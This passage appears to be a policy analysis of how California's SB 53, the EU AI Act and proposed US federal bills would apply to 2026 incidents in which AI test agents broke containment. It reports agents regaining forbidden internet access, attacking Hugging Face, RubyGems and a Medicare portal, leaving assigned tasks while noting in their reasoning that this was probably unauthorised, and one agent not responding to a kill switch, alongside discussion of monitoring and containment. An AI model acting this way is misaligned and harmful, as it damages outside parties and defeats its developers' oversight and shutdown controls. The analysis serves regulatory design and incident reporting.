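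The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's attorney general could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that today's models make a loss of control possible. OpenAI could reply that agents cheating on a test falls far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. LawAI thinks no developer can make this judgement with confidence.

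It is also unclear whether the internal model counts as a frontier model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not published its training compute. If the total was below 10^26 operations, only the conduct of the Sol agents would matter under SB 53.

If the clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. Officials would have learned little from it, because SB 53 requires only the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July and later published a 37-page account.

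The other two cases fit the clause less well. An agent that breaks into a government portal deceives the portal's owner, but the clause applies only if the agent deceives its developer. Unless the OpenAI and Anthropic agents also hid what they were doing from the companies, California law did not require a report.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The reporting duty in the AI Act depends on its definition of a serious incident, which is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

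- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only part of the definition of a serious incident that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, but LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a model could copy a company's entire database without causing a serious incident. The definition fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

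The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, has similar wording. LawAI reasons that the Commission must have meant to include breaches in which a model is the attacker, since it included cases in which a model copies its own weights. The Code also lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that developers must address.

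This argument is a persuasive account of the reporting duty's purpose. It would be a weaker basis for a fine, because neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. The Commission also could not fine developers of these models until 2 August, after all three breaches.

The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The internal model was never for sale, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks that Sol's part in the attack was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had been the only one involved, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident.

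OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not disclosed whether it reported the Medicare breach. OpenAI's uneven reporting suggests that the present wording leaves companies too much discretion over what to report.

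LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count, and to clarify when near misses do. It also suggests covering models that a company uses only internally if they have a substantial effect in the EU, and protecting companies that report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. That protection would encourage companies to be candid, but it should not cover the carelessness that caused the incident, or a developer could avoid a penalty by reporting first.

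### The two federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a covered incident. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced it on 23 July. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

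The U.S. House of Representatives draft might not cover the OpenAI incident, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once agents attack another company from it. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test was still structured after control had failed. Anthropic could make the same argument. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

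The draft also covers only technology that a company offers to others, which excludes the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol might fall outside it too, because a company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Sol earned nothing in 2025. If a court read the phrase as meaning one particular system, every new model would be exempt for at least part of its first year. A court could instead read it as meaning all of a company's large AI systems. That reading would make much more sense of the bill, but it is not plainly stated in the draft.

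Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act sets a higher threshold, requiring an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

No incident that the leading laboratories have recently disclosed has caused damage or deaths on that scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft could still apply, because it concerns the risk of harm and a judge could act before any harm occurred. Timing is a larger obstacle. The danger from the Hugging Face attack was greatest around 12 July, when OpenAI did not yet know about it. By 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, it had begun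 stopping the tests, so the government would have struggled to show that a disaster was imminent.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has described a broader aim. He wrote, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That test would fit the Hugging Face case much better than a test of imminent mass casualties, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards during the tests were too weak.

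*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival bill, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A continuing danger could therefore qualify without a forecast of when the harm would happen, although it would still have to be catastrophic.

The AEGIS draft includes a separate duty to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and it would override state rules on the same subject, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. If Congress used California's definition of a critical safety incident for that duty, the gaps described above would apply nationwide, and states could no longer close them.

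### Designing an incident threshold

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines why incident rules, as they stood in April 2026, miss events they should catch. The researchers drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, including an AI-assisted spying campaign and a flood of sexualised deepfakes. The criteria called for a full response in five cases, an alert in two and no action in three. The researchers were testing their own criteria and accept that other assessors might classify some cases differently. Their comparison with existing laws is more useful than these classifications.

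Gomez and colleagues object that both SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model's weights but usually cannot see what the thief does with them, and the people harmed may never learn that the model was involved. Global health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise treat a loss of developer control as reportable in itself, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

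They also compare the AI laws with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which EU financial firms report computer failures and attacks.

| Measure | SB 53's catastrophic risk | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage | More than €100,000 in losses |
| Duration | No test | More than 24 hours |
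| Geographical spread | No test | Two or more EU countries |
| Related incidents | Law considers each one alone | Firm adds up those with the same root cause |

The financial thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. DORA's thresholds are low because reporting is a modest burden, and a bank can check most of them from its own records within hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than a day, so it would have met DORA's 24-hour threshold. Unlike banks, which report trouble in their own services, AI developers would often be reporting damage to somebody else's, so they would find the other thresholds harder to apply.

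Counting related incidents together would have made a large difference in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, entered the Medicare portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. If all three arose from the same weakness in how OpenAI contained its agents, a rule like DORA's would have required the company to consider them together. Regulators might then have learned of the pattern before the July attack, if OpenAI had noticed the earlier breaches.

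Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such figures and requiring a report when one rises above an agreed tolerance, much as banks do with losses from fraud. If the tolerance were 0.09%, a report would be due once about 140,000 more people showed these risk factors. The tolerance would serve as a target, and exceeding it would trigger the report. Companies would first have to measure the same thing, which they do not yet do.

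LawAI recommends that California's definition of a reportable incident list events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. Under that definition, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have required a report by about mid-June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A state executive order already calls for a wider definition that would cover such incidents.

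Lower thresholds would produce many more reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models, according to an Axios report that LawAI cites. If each case took an hour to read, 30,000 of them would occupy about 15 officials for a year. A state could reduce the work by accepting one report for each group of related events and requiring immediate notice only when an agent reaches an outside system.

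### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have breached a standing duty

If the law had required developers to keep test agents off the internet unless the developer had approved the access, OpenAI would have breached it by 26 May, 46 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. No one would have needed to show that the access was dangerous or had caused damage.

Someone at OpenAI noticed almost at once, but the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In this case, a target would have helped OpenAI detect the problem earlier only if the law had also required staff to report a breach to someone with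 the power to stop the tests.

Outsiders were even less likely to notice. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert, so the victim found the attack before the developer did. OpenAI later commissioned an independent review from METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the warnings in May and most of the company's response. A regulator with investigative powers could have chosen which dates to examine.

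Whether OpenAI would have been liable depends on how strict the duty was. An absolute duty of containment would have made the company liable on 26 May, even though it had tested the isolation and the agents got around it using flaws nobody had reported. Under a duty of reasonable care, the case against OpenAI would be stronger from 8 July, when it had resumed testing without working out how much the earlier activity mattered.

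OpenAI had also left its main monitoring system off during these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, for a system it improved after learning what to look for. Still, the estimate is a good reason for a containment law to require monitoring during tests, when developers deliberately weaken other safeguards to see what a model can do.

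A duty to keep agents within their authorised scope would have covered all three cases more directly. OpenAI's agents left their assigned tasks when they entered Hugging Face, and some wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised. The Medicare breach would very likely count too. Anthropic's cases are less certain, because a wrongly configured test may present a real company's system to the model as part of the exercise. Anthropic would then have breached its own duty to contain the test, even if its models had followed instructions.

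A shutdown duty would have helped little in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could stop the tests and began doing so on 19 July, but for the previous eight days nobody knew there was a reason to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it by hand. Under H.R. 9917, OpenAI could claim that it had kept the ability to shut the system down because the manual method eventually worked. A better-drafted duty would set a time limit for shutdown.

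### What did stop the work

In July, OpenAI stopped its own work after the alert. It ended the tests, quarantined the internal model's weights and moved staff to security and alignment. It also held back some of its training, in one case until late August. These steps delayed research considerably, and OpenAI chose when each part of the work could restart.

OpenAI has since written a more precise trigger for itself. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that it trains or tests with tools.

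Every state's reporting deadline is far longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and OpenAI had noticed immediately, its report could have reached officials as late as 11 July, the day the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 23 July. Reports can help officials prevent later incidents, but developers need their own stopping rules for an attack that unfolds in three days.

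The US government had separately stopped two Anthropic models through export controls. Anthropic halted access on 12 June because of the restrictions, the government lifted them on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The suspension began before the Hugging Face attack and more than six weeks before Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches, so it was not a response to either.

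The suspension shows that US officials can take a leading model out of use under existing law. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety statute. They exist to control who receives a technology, so they need not specify how dangerous a model must be, what its developer must fix or what evidence would end a suspension. An official could use them against a safe model for political reasons, or lift them from a dangerous one in exchange for a trade concession.

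Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would need a judge's order. The draft would therefore probably prevent another suspension like the one in June unless the government could show an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, because it lost access to its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Congress could still allow the short suspension considered earlier, which would require weaker evidence. A confirmed attack by a model on an outside system would trigger it, and a judge would decide whether to extend it.
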